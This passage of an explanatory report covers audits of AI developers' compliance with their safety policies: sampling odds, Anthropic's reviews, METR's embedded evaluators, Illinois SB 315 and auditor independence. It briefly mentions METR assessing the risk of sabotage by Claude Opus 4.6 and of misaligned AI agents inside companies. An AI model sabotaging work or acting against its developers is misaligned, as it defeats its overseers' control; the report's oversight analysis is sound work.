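The third check is the easiest to forget. If an engineer copied the weights from a backup server, the auditor could examine all 2,400 grants and not find the copy. To find it, the auditor has to start from the storage logs and work back to the approvals.

Suppose that in three of the 60 sampled grants, employees approved their own access. That 5% rate suggests roughly 120 cases over the year. The auditor might report publicly that Larch did not fully comply, give the figure of three in 60, and add that it found no access outside the approval system but did not examine Larch's cloud provider. Larch's board would get a fuller report with the names, the servers and the repairs needed.

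A sample with no violations is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. If 5% of all grants broke the rule, a random sample of 60 would still contain no violations about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If just one of the 2,400 grants was part of a theft, the sample would include it only one time in 40. Sampling can reveal careless habits but will probably miss a single thief, which is why Brundage and colleagues don't expect AAL-2 to catch sophisticated fraud.

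The auditor would also have checked only what Larch promised. Even if a colleague had approved every grant of access, a foreign intelligence service might still be able to steal the weights.

### What outside reviewers have done so far

Anthropic and G42 had both promised compliance reviews by May 2025, but neither appears to have published the results by early December 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The reviewer could check, for example, whether at least 200 employees received each unredacted risk report, or whether the board got its quarterly updates on possible breaches. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review's focus, so the reviewer wouldn't be expected to judge whether a risk report reached the right conclusion.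 Anthropic also doesn't promise to publish the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it has commissioned the review.

Anthropic's internal check from 2024 suggests what such a review might find. Besides the tests that were three days late, the company reported that some evaluations left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and that in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. It had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy. Outsiders would have struggled to discover any of this. But Anthropic was judging itself, and it concluded that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

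Other companies have promised narrower checks. OpenAI's framework provides for outside audits of its security controls, according to Homewood and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no mention of internal or external audits in two of the other frameworks it examined.

METR has published most of the outside reviews done with access to a company, but these reviews assess risk rather than whether the company follows its safety policy. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR used the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one (METR, 2026).

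METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, so that METR could assess the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the company. Public ratings draw on almost no evidence about internal models.

Anthropic extended METR's access in October 2026. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators can see this material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal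 AI Tools* (2026). This keeps sensitive files off METR's own systems, though it might also make it easier for Anthropic to see what the evaluators are looking at. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require redactions.

Two sets of reviews show the difference the new terms made. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or block their review, though it did neither. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came two weeks later. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence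 METR had found most informative, so readers had to take more on trust.

The new access also led to a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders usually can't challenge a company's decision about whether its model has crossed a threshold, but METR could because it had seen the evidence.

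None of this is a compliance review. METR's access in October looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1, but the assessment covered one kind of risk and came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. The embedded evaluators may review compliance later. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments".

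### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of AI companies' safety commitments. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Auditors must have suitable experience, be given all the materials they need, and follow the company's security rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

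Companies must complete an audit every year and publish a redacted report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). A company might therefore pay no more for a first violation than for an AAL-2 audit.

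According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow the same basic model as the Illinois law. Neither requires an outside audit, though New York's legislature originally passed such a requirement. The NYU center says it was dropped after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. In Illinois, tech companies lobbied hard against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

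More laws may follow. California's governor has proposed independent verification, Virginia is studying a system of independent verification organizations, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee such organizations.

The EU's Code of Practice seems to call for outside assessment mainly of models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for the kind of framework the Code requires, lists "Independent external assessors" under post-release monitoring of models. Homewood and colleagues report that the Code's third draft recommended that companies assess their own adherence to their frameworks.

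### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that is too strict. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though it said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Homewood and colleagues rate both consulting firms and evaluation firms such as METR as low in compliance review expertise, so Anthropic may still need someone else to review its compliance.

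Reviewers can lose independence through social ties as well as money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the work. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports exclude people who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, dating or living with an employee, but not friends of employees or people who share a building with them.

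Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The objection about access seems the strongest, because it would hold even if METR's staff had no personal ties to Anthropic.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company, and that people moving between auditors and AI companies wait before working on an audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other fields typically limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which might be too strict for AI because there are so few large developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would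 inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the United States has done for financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

Under these rules, the company would still pay for its own audit. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues therefore require someone else to pay, and they wanted progress on other ways of funding audits by the end of 2026. For example, companies could pay into a common fund, but this would help much less if each company still picked its own auditor. From 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law won't be able to refuse an audit, but they will still hire the auditor themselves.
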